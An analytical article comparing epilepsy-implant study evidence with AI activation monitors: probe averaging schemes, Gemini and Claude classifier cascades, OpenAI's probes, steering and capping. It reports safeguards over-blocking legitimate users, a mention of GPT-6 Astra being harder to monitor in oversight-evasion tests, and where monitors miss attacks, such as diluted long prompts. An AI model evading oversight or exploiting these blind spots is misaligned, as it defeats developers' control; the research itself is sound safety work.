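When patients who are doing badly keep leaving a study, the average improves even if nobody gets better. This could well have happened in Nair's study, where twenty patients left because they chose not to replace the stimulator, ten because they wanted to try other treatments, and eight because the device was not effective enough.

To check for this, Nair and colleagues repeated the analysis using only patients who completed the study, so the same people contributed to every year. In a second analysis, they carried forward each departing patient's last result through year nine. Both analyses showed a similar improvement over time, which is good evidence that departures did not cause the upward trend.

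The size of the benefit is less certain. The headline figure is that 73% of patients had at least halved their seizures, but this falls to 67% (153 of 229) when patients' last results are carried forward. Under the least favourable assumption, that nobody who failed to complete the study had improved, at most about 118 of the original 256 patients, or 46%, would count as successes. That assumption is too harsh, since some people left for unrelated reasons, but even a benefit for only about half of patients would be worth having, and departures alone cannot account for the result.

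### Changes in drugs and settings

The lack of a control group is a bigger problem, because so much else changed during the nine years. Only 22 of the 229 patients were on the same drugs and similar doses at their last follow-up as at the start:

| Drugs at last follow-up, compared with the start | Patients | Median reduction in seizures | Seizures at least halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 22 | 71% | 64% |
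| Increased | 52 | 68% | 63% |
| Some increased, some decreased | 139 | 73% | 68% |
| Decreased | 16 | 96% | 75% |

Nair and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups and concluded that the reduction in seizures was not significantly associated with drug changes. The drugs may still have made a difference, because physicians tend to add drugs when a patient is doing badly and withdraw them when a patient is doing well. An effective new drug could bring a struggling patient to the same level as the others, making the groups look alike. The "no change" group may also include people who tried several drugs and returned to their original ones.

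Christopher Anderson further objects that some patients could, in theory, have improved without any stimulation, because the implant's recordings also help physicians choose drugs and plan surgery. He also expects patients to benefit as physicians gradually learn how to set the device for them. The steady improvement over nine years could therefore reflect slow changes in the brain, better settings, better drugs, or all of these.

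The case described by Tjong and Peng shows how the effects can add up. The man's speech seizures fell from about five a day to one a day during two years of programming, though he still had three to five convulsions a year. His physicians then kept the implant's settings constant and added the drug lamotrigine, increasing the dose over a year and a half. The convulsions stopped, and the speech seizures fell to about one a week, 97% below the starting rate. Researchers who compared only the first and last figures in a long-term study could credit the implant with the whole reduction, although speech seizures had fallen by 80% before the drug was added.

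Nair and colleagues acknowledge that expectation, a prolonged placebo response and regression to the mean could have influenced their results. They argue that patients with such long-standing epilepsy were unlikely to improve this much for so long on their own, and that the blinded trial had already shown an effect. Both points have some force, but the blinded trial found an advantage of only about a quarter over sham stimulation. In the long-term study, 18.4% of patients had at least one seizure-free year, which is no better than the remission rates Anderson cites for drug treatment. This comparison does not show that the implant failed to help, because RNS patients may have had epilepsy that was harder to treat; a third had already had surgery for it. But the patients whose seizures fell by 75% also had years of other care, so the implant's own share of that reduction could be much smaller.

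### Results since approval

Patients treated more recently seem to have improved faster. The FDA required a further study after approving the device, and NeurologyLive's *Neurostimulation Shows Sustained Seizure Reductions in Drug-Resistant Focal Epilepsy* (2026) reports its results for 324 patients with implants at 32 US centres. The median reduction in seizures was 62.5% after six months and 82% after three years, compared with 58% after three years in the earlier group.

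The closest available study to an independent look at ordinary practice is a review of patient charts. *Real-world experience with direct brain-responsive neurostimulation for focal onset seizures* (2020) covered patients at eight centres who had been treated for at least a year. CURE Epilepsy's *Actual Experience with Direct Brain-Responsive Neurostimulation for Focal Onset Seizures* (2020) reports seizure reductions among the study's 150 patients of 67% after one year, 75% after two and 82% after three or more. These figures are reassuringly similar to the post-approval results, but the study excluded anyone who stopped using the device within a year.

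Some of the apparent progress may come from differences between the studies. The post-approval patients started with a median of six disabling seizures a month, compared with 10.2 in the nine-year group, and fewer of them had already tried surgery or vagus nerve stimulation. Researchers also collected the post-approval patients' starting seizure rates retrospectively, whereas the earlier patients had kept records before getting their implants. If someone who actually had six seizures a month remembers eight, and later has two, the calculated reduction is 75% instead of 67%. The 82% figure covers 255 patients, according to NeuroPace, so it leaves out about a fifth of those with implants.

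NeuroPace's product page shows the 82% next to 40% for deep brain stimulation and 44% for vagus nerve stimulation, and includes a note that the studies had different designs. That note matters more than the chart, because none of the three figures comes from a comparison between the treatments.

The post-approval researchers suggest that better programming may explain part of the improvement, specifically raising the charge density gradually and using 200 Hz stimulation more often. These changes affect the current the device delivers and don't make the detector more accurate. So even if the researchers are right, the faster improvement is not evidence that physicians have become better at fitting the detector to the patient.

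## Activation monitors in tests and in deployed services

The designer of an activation monitor, like a physician setting the RNS detector, must choose how much signal the system collects before it makes a decision. The implant averages line length over a window of time, while a probe averages its scores over a run of tokens. The type of average largely determines how quickly the probe reacts and what it misses.

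### From token scores to an alarm

A linear probe gives token $j$ the score $s_j = w \cdot x_j$, where $x_j$ is the list of that token's activations and $w$ is the list of learned weights. The simplest monitor averages these scores over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Taking this average nearly eliminates the effect of a stray high score, but also that of a real attack in a long text. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is about 0.0001.

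An *exponential moving average* gives recent tokens more weight:

$$E_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)E_{j-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0$$

The monitor raises an alarm if $E_j$ ever passes the threshold. Suppose the weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the token score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. The average goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, passing 0.9 on the fourth token.

A third method takes the plain average of every run of $m$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

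$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_{t}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=t-m+1}^{t} s_j$$

The table compares these methods at a threshold of 0.9.

| Method | Tokens needed after the score jumps to 1 | Highest average if only one token scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 1 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moving average, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 22 | 0.1 |
| Rolling window of 10 tokens | 10 | 0.1 |
| Rolling window of 16 tokens | 15 | 0.06 |

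As with the implant's short windows, the methods that react fastest also respond most to isolated spikes. Twenty-two tokens is roughly a sentence.

The implant's line-length detector usually compares a short window of the signal with a moving background, whereas these probes use a fixed threshold. A security engineer whose whole conversation scores fairly high stays close to that threshold. A moving background would help that user, but a conversation that gradually turned harmful would raise its own background, as a long seizure does, making the harm harder to detect.

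Taking the maximum also makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, a problem the plain average doesn't have. Suppose each separate ten-token stretch of harmless text has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe. A 1,000-token prompt then has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a 900,000-token prompt has about an 8.6% chance.

### Google DeepMind's Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues ran into both problems when they tested probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes only on short prompts and conversations because the activations for long ones would not fit in their processors' memory. They then tested the probes on prompts chosen to differ from the training data. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

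The harmless test prompts included ordinary coding requests and security questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Security experts selected and labelled many of the short examples. The team made long prompts, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by combining a request with whole code repositories. It put harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

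The team chose each probe's threshold to minimize weighted error on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on security questions that resemble attacks 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks.

The weights apply to rates, not individual requests, so they favor legitimate users less heavily than they appear to. In the earlier example of a million requests a day with 100 harmful ones, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 requests, and ten points of misses is ten attacks. At that base rate, one missed attack counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

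The results show how much depends on the way a probe combines its token scores:

| Error rate | Linear, mean | Linear, moving average | Attention | Attention, rolling window | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
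| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |

The linear probe with a plain average missed nearly every long attack, as expected from the dilution arithmetic. The moving average fixed that, but it flagged more than one in eight ordinary long prompts and three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

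An *attention probe* learns which tokens matter and gives them more weight in the average. This works well on short prompts but fails on long ones, where ordinary tokens can outweigh the harmful ones. If each of 100 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, they make up 99% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only about 10% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones.

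The probe the team selected takes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It missed 3.03% of long attacks, although its training included no long prompts. In exchange, the false alarm rate on ordinary long prompts rose from zero to 1.23%.

An attention probe trained on long prompts also solved the problem, missing only 1.34% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times as much compute. The team also had AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, try about 2,500 designs. The best did about as well as the selected probe, and some of the apparent progress during the search was noise in the scoring.

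The long-prompt failure is the most useful result for anyone who runs such a monitor. A developer who had tested the attention probe only on short prompts would have seen a 10% miss rate and had no warning of the 88% miss rate on long ones. RNS physicians are in a similar position when they choose settings using data from a month without stimulation and then turn stimulation on.

The study covers only the user's input. The probe classifies the conversation so far before the model answers, so the results can't show how many tokens into a harmful answer a monitor would fire.

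### What a cascade adds

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. On a service with a million such prompts a day, that would be 7,000 false alarms, which is too many if each one leads to a refusal but tolerable if it only leads to a further check.

When the Gemini team's probe passed its least certain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone. Passing on more than the best share made the results worse, because Flash's answers then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more often right. The error bars overlap for most of these settings, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

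The cost saving is much clearer. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the larger model, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on the share of prompts it passes on. One version matched or beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which means it passed on about 2% of prompts.

The second stage doesn't have to be another language model. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built the whole cascade into one probe. Let $z$ be the average activation over the prompt. The probe first computes the ordinary linear score, and adds further terms only if it is still unsure:

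$$s = w_0 + w \cdot z + (\text{terms in pairs of activations}) + (\text{terms in threes}) + \dots$$

After each step it converts $s$ into a probability of harm and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1, so clear cases need no more computation than a linear probe. In tests on four models, the cascade did about as well as computing every term for every prompt, and on average used only slightly more computation than the linear probe. For some kinds of harmful prompt, the extra terms raised accuracy by up to 10% over a linear probe. But because the method averages over the whole prompt, it would probably miss short attacks in very long inputs, as the plain average did on Gemini.

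### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system also monitors the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in three steps:

1. A linear probe reads the activations from the model's layers at every token while the model writes, and smooths its scores with a moving average.
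2. If the smoothed score crosses a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 trained to judge the text.
3. The system adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

The probe must score an unfinished answer, but its training labels describe whole exchanges. Two exchanges can share a harmless opening before one gives dangerous instructions and the other discusses ordinary chemistry. Standard training would push the probe towards a score of "50% harmful" throughout the shared opening.

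The team avoided this by making some tokens count for more in training. If $\bar z_t$ is the smoothed score at token $t$, that token's share of the training error is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

with $\tau$ set to 1. A token that scores 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs it a great deal. That is a sensible rule for a system in which a single alarm ends the answer.

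The team smoothed the scores over 16 tokens during training, but the deployed monitor uses the exponential moving average because it requires storing only one number between tokens. The implant's designers chose simple running averages for a similar reason.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on live traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, which records what the system would have done without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Per million requests, that is 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million were harmful and the system refused 95 of them, about 19% of its refusals would be correct, compared with less than 1% for the probe with a 1% false-positive rate in the earlier example.

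A shadow deployment is open-loop. Nobody received a refusal, so the 0.05% does not include the extra attempts users would make by rewording refused requests.

The published predecessor refused 0.38% of requests and added 23% to the cost of running the model. The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% is impressive, but the probe deserves little of the credit for it. The team also rebuilt the older design and tested two intermediate ones:

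| System | Computing cost (rebuilt older design = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads input and output together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073% of requests, so most of the improvement came from changes made before the probe was added. The two intermediate systems, which had no probe, refused slightly fewer requests than the final one. The probe clearly reduced computation, to an eighth of what the cascade needed without it.

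The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the cost the rebuilt design added, not of the cost of running Claude. If the rebuilt design added 23% to the cost of running Claude, as the published one did, the new system would add about 0.8%. But the rebuilt and published designs may not have cost the same.

The probe also has an advantage over a second text classifier because it makes different mistakes from the first. On attempted attacks, its scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, and combining the probe with the small classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier paper, also found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. However, the probe raised more alarms on harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

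### Comparison with the model's own refusals

Most models already refuse many harmful requests, so a monitor is useful only if it catches some that the model doesn't refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested whether monitors do this in October 2026, using 15 open models and 38 probes and similar monitors (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*).

The 2,248 test prompts had misleading wording. Some were harmful requests disguised by slang, technical terms or a respectable justification. Others were harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as one for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones.

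Any monitor can catch more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall. To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused.

| Detector, at the model's own false-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 23% |
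| Linear probe, read at the end of the request | 32% |
| Classifier that sees only the text, same training examples as the linear probe | 33% |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Latent Guard, an existing monitor, compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. It does much better just before the reply, where the median gain over a model's own refusals was 7 percentage points. (The medians in the table differ by more because they can come from different models.)

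The trouble is that the activations just before the reply also contain the model's decision about whether to refuse. To find out which of the two the monitor was reading, the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that model A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused than to one that A answered, counting only prompts on which A and B disagreed. Then

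$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both monitors measured only harmfulness and gave the same prompt the same score, $\Pi$ would be 0. Every prompt that A refused is one that B answered, so if $\pi_{AB}$ were 0.7, for example, $\pi_{BA}$ would be 0.3. $\Pi$ rises as each monitor follows its own model's decision more closely. Just before the reply, $\Pi$ was 0.42 for Latent Guard, close to the 0.49 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal. At the end of the request, $\Pi$ was between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 monitors.

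Every monitor that clearly beat the model's refusals had a high $\Pi$. Mishra and colleagues conclude that these monitors give an early copy of the model's decision and so are a poor independent check on it. The more independent monitors did no better than the refusals.

Part of the gain was also an artefact of counting a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a list. When the researchers audited 135 replies that this rule had counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others hedged, gave a sanitised version or refused in different words. With better labels, the models' own refusals would look stronger and the monitors weaker.

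The paper cites a similar result by Karne, also from 2026, in which monitors flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Karne attributes this to explicit wording, which makes a request easier both to detect and to refuse.

This seriously challenges the idea that activations reveal harm that the model's behaviour doesn't. It is weaker evidence against the deployed systems, because the 4.5% false-alarm rate is about 90 times the share of requests that Anthropic's system refuses, and detectors may rank differently at the two rates. The researchers also read prompts at only two positions and didn't test attention probes, rolling windows or any monitor that follows the answer as the model writes it.

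The third reason is that a service uses its monitor in addition to the model's refusals, so two detectors that each catch 32% are still worth having if they catch different prompts. Some evidence suggests they do. When harmful requests came with a respectable justification, the models refused only 4.7% of them, while some monitors at the end of the request caught up to 26%. The most informative figure would be the share of *answered* harmful prompts that a monitor catches, measured with careful labels and at a false-alarm rate a public service could accept.

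Cunningham and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer and the monitor failed to flag it, so a refusal counted as a defence for every monitor. Any difference between monitors therefore came from exchanges the model had answered, and on those the probe nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier. About 1.4% of roughly 7,000 stored attacks succeeded against the best probe, but calculating its recall would also require the number that would have succeeded with no monitor.

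### Probes in public services

Google already runs its probes in public versions of Gemini, but the error rates the Gemini team published come from test sets, not from the live service.

OpenAI added probes, which it calls activation classifiers, to the two more capable GPT-5.6 models in July, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When a probe fires, the service stops showing new text while a separate check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue. OpenAI trains and tunes the probes separately for each model. It kept the same safeguards for the versions it released in August, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*.

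With this arrangement, a false alarm from the probe causes a short pause, and the user loses the answer only if the second check is also wrong. The first stage can therefore be sensitive, like the RNS detector, because its false alarms do little harm.

On deliberately difficult examples, the full monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not give a false-positive rate alongside these figures. In cybersecurity, the check on prompts had a recall of 74.9%, and the check on the model's output had a recall of 79.8%. If a detection in either place counts towards the overall figure, two checks with independent errors would together catch about 95% of harmful cases. They caught 80.6%, so the two checks seem to miss largely the same cases. Determined attackers still get past monitors of all these kinds.

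OpenAI also uses probes internally. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors tool-using models' own conduct during training and testing. Probes run at every token the model writes and pass suspicious activity to a series of automated investigators that use more compute. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

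This monitoring adds about 20% to the computation required for the activity it covers, nearly as much as the 23% that made Anthropic's older system hard to deploy. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas even a small language model needs about 8 billion. The investigators must therefore account for nearly all of the 20%, so the added computation depends on how often the probes trigger them and how much work they do each time.

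Probes may become more important as other kinds of monitoring get harder. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and that the company named activation monitoring as one possible remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the public release has a monitor for unauthorised actions on all use that involves tools, but it describes that monitor as reading the model's reasoning and actions.

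### Legitimate users who get blocked

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their safeguards stop some legitimate work. OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It says they also get in the way of benign users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A count of blocks includes both correct and false detections, as the implant's daily counts do, so a tenfold rise could mean much better detection, a much lower threshold or both.

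OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the next model's checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no direct connection to security. If the monitor for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. A task that reaches the model through a developer's own software stops, so a false alarm there ends legitimate work.

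When the safety classifiers in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, flag a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. These classifiers may use probes like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but this is less certain than it is for GPT-5.6. Anthropic trains them to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. They lean towards caution, and SecurityBrief UK reports that they can block harmless prompts that they can't tell are safe. Anthropic later loosened the rules a little, and Fable 5.1 permits some searching for software vulnerabilities.

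The clearest evidence of false alarms comes from biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the biggest improvement on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. If the update let no additional dangerous requests through, at least that share of the earlier switches had been unnecessary. This is consistent with the announcement's description of the change as a large reduction in false positives.

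Anthropic originally planned to limit Claude's help with one kind of request without the visible sign that users get when they are switched to a weaker model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on measures to make Claude less effective at helping people develop competing frontier models. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the *System Card*, the company planned to alter requests and steer the model in a narrow set of cases without telling the user. After strong criticism, it changed the plan within 48 hours, and the switch to Opus 4.8 is now always visible.

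Most RNS patients can't feel their stimulation, but they know they have the implant, and their physician can read its log. If Claude had silently steered a researcher by mistake, the researcher would have received a worse answer and had no reason to suspect a false alarm. Anthropic would then have received fewer complaints, making it harder to learn how often its detector was wrong.

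## Experiments that intervene while a model is working

Anthropic's shadow deployment recorded what a monitor would have done but did not intervene. When a system interrupts or alters a model, the result also depends on when the system acts and how the model responds.

### Four points at which a system can act

Latency means something different depending on when a system acts. It can act before the model writes its first token, while the model is writing, before the user sees the text, or before an action by an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

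| When the system acts | What the detector can use | Latency | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | The request | Time from the end of the request to the decision | The user gets no answer |
| During generation | The request and the answer so far | Tokens written between the start of harmful content and the alarm | The answer breaks off or changes |
| Before the user sees the text | The same, including tokens still hidden from the user | Harmful tokens that reach the user before the cut-off | The user waits, or loses the answer |
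| Before an agent acts | The task so far and the proposed action | Harmful actions the agent performs before the system intervenes | The task stalls or goes off course |

Acting before the first token can prevent harmful text, but the detector has the least information at that point. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read only the final token of the request. They caught most plainly worded harmful requests, missed many of the same requests when they were disguised, and flagged some harmless requests that sounded alarming. Lowering the threshold would catch more disguised requests but cause more false alarms. The probes came from a design whose second stage runs only if the probe fires, so nothing later corrects a miss.

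*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues that a detector which compares one layer's activations with a harmless reference will miss any attack that makes those activations look harmless. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show how easy such attacks are. Mitra's experiments addressed that question, but in November 2026 Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code and said the results were not supported.

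### Holding text back

A probe's computation adds almost no delay. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes ran in under a millisecond while generation took 50 to 500 milliseconds, whereas a separate guard model adds its full running time. A probe's delay therefore comes mostly from waiting for enough evidence, as it does for the implant.

A service can hide some of this delay by displaying text a few tokens behind the model. If the monitor needs $D$ tokens to raise an alarm and the service holds back $B$ tokens, then

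$$\text{harmful tokens the user sees} = \max(0,\ D - B)$$

The moving average with a weight of 0.1 took 22 tokens to cross its threshold, so without a buffer the user would see about a sentence of harmful text. A 22-token buffer would keep that text from the user. At 50 tokens a second, it would delay the first word by 0.44 seconds, and the rest would appear at normal speed. Holding back a whole 1,000-token answer would delay it by 20 seconds. A short buffer doesn't help when an answer's harm becomes clear only after several paragraphs.

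A buffer is attractive mainly because it lets the designer use a slower, steadier detector. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a rule called "delay-k", which stops the answer after the detector has flagged $k$ tokens. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000 and its errors are independent. A rule that stops at the first flag will cut off 39% of harmless 500-token answers, while one that waits for three flags will cut off only 1.4%.

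Real errors tend to cluster because a sensitive word often recurs in the same answer, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. Flags also accumulate in long texts, and the same detector would reach three flags in 88% of harmless 5,000-token answers. Counting flags only within a short stretch of text would reduce this problem.

### Probes that read the answer as it is written

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested four probes and two text monitors on answers written by an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. A monitor raised an alarm the first time its score crossed a threshold, and any safe answer that triggered an alarm counted as a false alarm.

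| Monitor | Harmful answers caught | Median position of first alarm | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, plain average | 90.8% | 29.1% of the way through | 8.1% |
| Probe, latest token only | 61.8% | 25.7% | 14.5% |
| Probe, attention | 82.4% | 15.4% | 4.7% |
| Probe, rolling average | 91.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| Text monitor trained on the same kind of data | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text monitor | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |

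The rolling probe was clearly the best of the four. Qwen3Guard caught slightly more and fired much sooner, but it flagged over three times as many safe answers and needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation. In a 500-token answer, the median first alarm would come around token 72 for the rolling probe and token 17 for Qwen3Guard. Because an answer has barely begun by token 17, Qwen3Guard's early alarms probably depend largely on the request, which it also receives as input.

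These positions don't show whether the alarms came in time, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. If dangerous instructions start at token 100, an alarm at token 72 prevents all of them. If they start at token 10, the user has already seen 62 tokens of them. The median also leaves out harmful answers that the monitor missed, just as the implant's average delay leaves out missed seizures. *TRACE* (2026), another study of streaming detection, also measures an alarm's position as a share of the answer, so its results don't show whether alarms came in time either. The benchmark in the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) is better suited to measuring latency because it tests whether a detector stays silent during a harmless opening and then identifies where the unsafe content begins.

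Some false alarms occur because a legitimate biology question can contain the same technical terms as a dangerous one. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained to rely less on isolated words. The probe averages scores over 16-token windows, and during training an exchange's score is the mean of its eight highest-scoring windows. The windows overlap, so all eight can fall within a passage of 23 tokens.

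At a false-positive rate of 1%, this probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong streaming probes, a relative gain such as going from 60% to about 81%. Waiting for sustained evidence probably delays the alarm, but the team did not measure how much harmful text a user would see before the system stopped.

### Stopping compared with steering

Guan and colleagues also compared ways a system could respond to an alarm. They took a model trained to refuse harmful requests and trained it further on harmless data, which weakened its refusals. Attacks on the weakened model succeeded 50.0% of the time. Replacing flagged answers with a refusal cut this to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to rewrite flagged answers safely worked equally well on this model, with 12.0% of harmless prompts refused, but its success varied more between models.

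The third option, generating the answer again with stronger steering, gave inconsistent results and made attacks more successful at some thresholds. On the same steered model, blocking cut the attack success rate from 63.9% to 5.6%.

Blocking has a built-in advantage over steering because a standard refusal contains no harmful instructions. Blocking therefore works whenever the probe fires, while steering also has to change the answer in the right way. But the researchers scored completed answers by replaying them through a larger model, so the figures describe a service that holds back the whole answer until it has been checked. A service that displays text as it generates it would stop less. The attackers also didn't adapt their prompts to the monitor.

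Constant steering, with no monitor to trigger it, did poorly in the same study. Under one type of attack, the unmodified models gave harmful answers 41.1% of the time. Two simple steering methods left that figure at about 41%. A more elaborate one reduced it to 30.8%, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 20.5% to 28.1% and lowered the average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 65.9% to 61.6%. Steering needs to be more selective to compete with training the models to refuse, which reduced harmful answers to 2.7%.

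### Conditional steering, capping and feedback

*Conditional activation steering* switches steering on only for certain requests. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two directions in the model's activations. A condition vector $c$ represents harmful requests, and a behaviour vector $v$ points from compliance towards refusal. If $h$ is the model's activations at a layer, the rule is

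$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The switch $g$ is 1 if the similarity between $h$ and its projection onto $c$ is on the "harmful" side of a threshold, and 0 otherwise. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the original software checks this condition only while the model processes the prompt. Once on, the steering therefore continues whatever the model writes. The RNS System, by contrast, checks the signal again after each treatment.

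*Activation capping* corrects the activations only when they leave their usual range. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a January study from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, identified a direction $v$ that separates a model's usual helpful-assistant character from other characters it can play. Capping sets a minimum, $\tau$, for the activations' position along that direction:

$$h' = h - v\cdot\min(h\cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

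Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. If the activations score 3, the rule adds $2v$, which raises the score to 5. If they score 7, the rule changes nothing. Capping corrects by exactly the shortfall, whereas the implant delivers a preset burst.

The third method comes from *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, which borrows the PID controller used in industrial machinery. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. At layer $k$, the steering vector is

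$$u_k = K_P\,\delta_k + K_I\,(\delta_0+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_{k-1}) + K_D\,(\delta_k-\delta_{k-1})$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the average gap between the desired and undesired activations at that layer, and the three constants weight the terms. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to gaps that persisted through earlier layers, and the third dampens sudden changes to prevent overshooting.

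| Method and model | Effect on harmful output | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering, Qwen 1.5 Chat | Refusals of harmful prompts: 45.8% → 90.7% | Refusals of harmless prompts: 0% → 2.2% |
| Conditional steering, OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Conditional steering, Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |
| Capping, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers | No overall loss on four ability tests |
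| PID steering, Gemma2-2B | Toxic output: 4.17% → 0.51% | MMLU score: 53.1 → 51.3 |
| PID steering, Llama3-8B | Toxic output: 5.80% → 0.72% | MMLU score: 65.3 → 64.5 |

The table doesn't provide a basis for ranking the methods, because each was tested on different prompts. The conditional-steering results are impressive, but the method produces a refusal, which a service could issue directly once the condition was met. The harmless test prompts were also everyday instructions, which are much easier to tell from harmful ones than a security engineer's questions would be.

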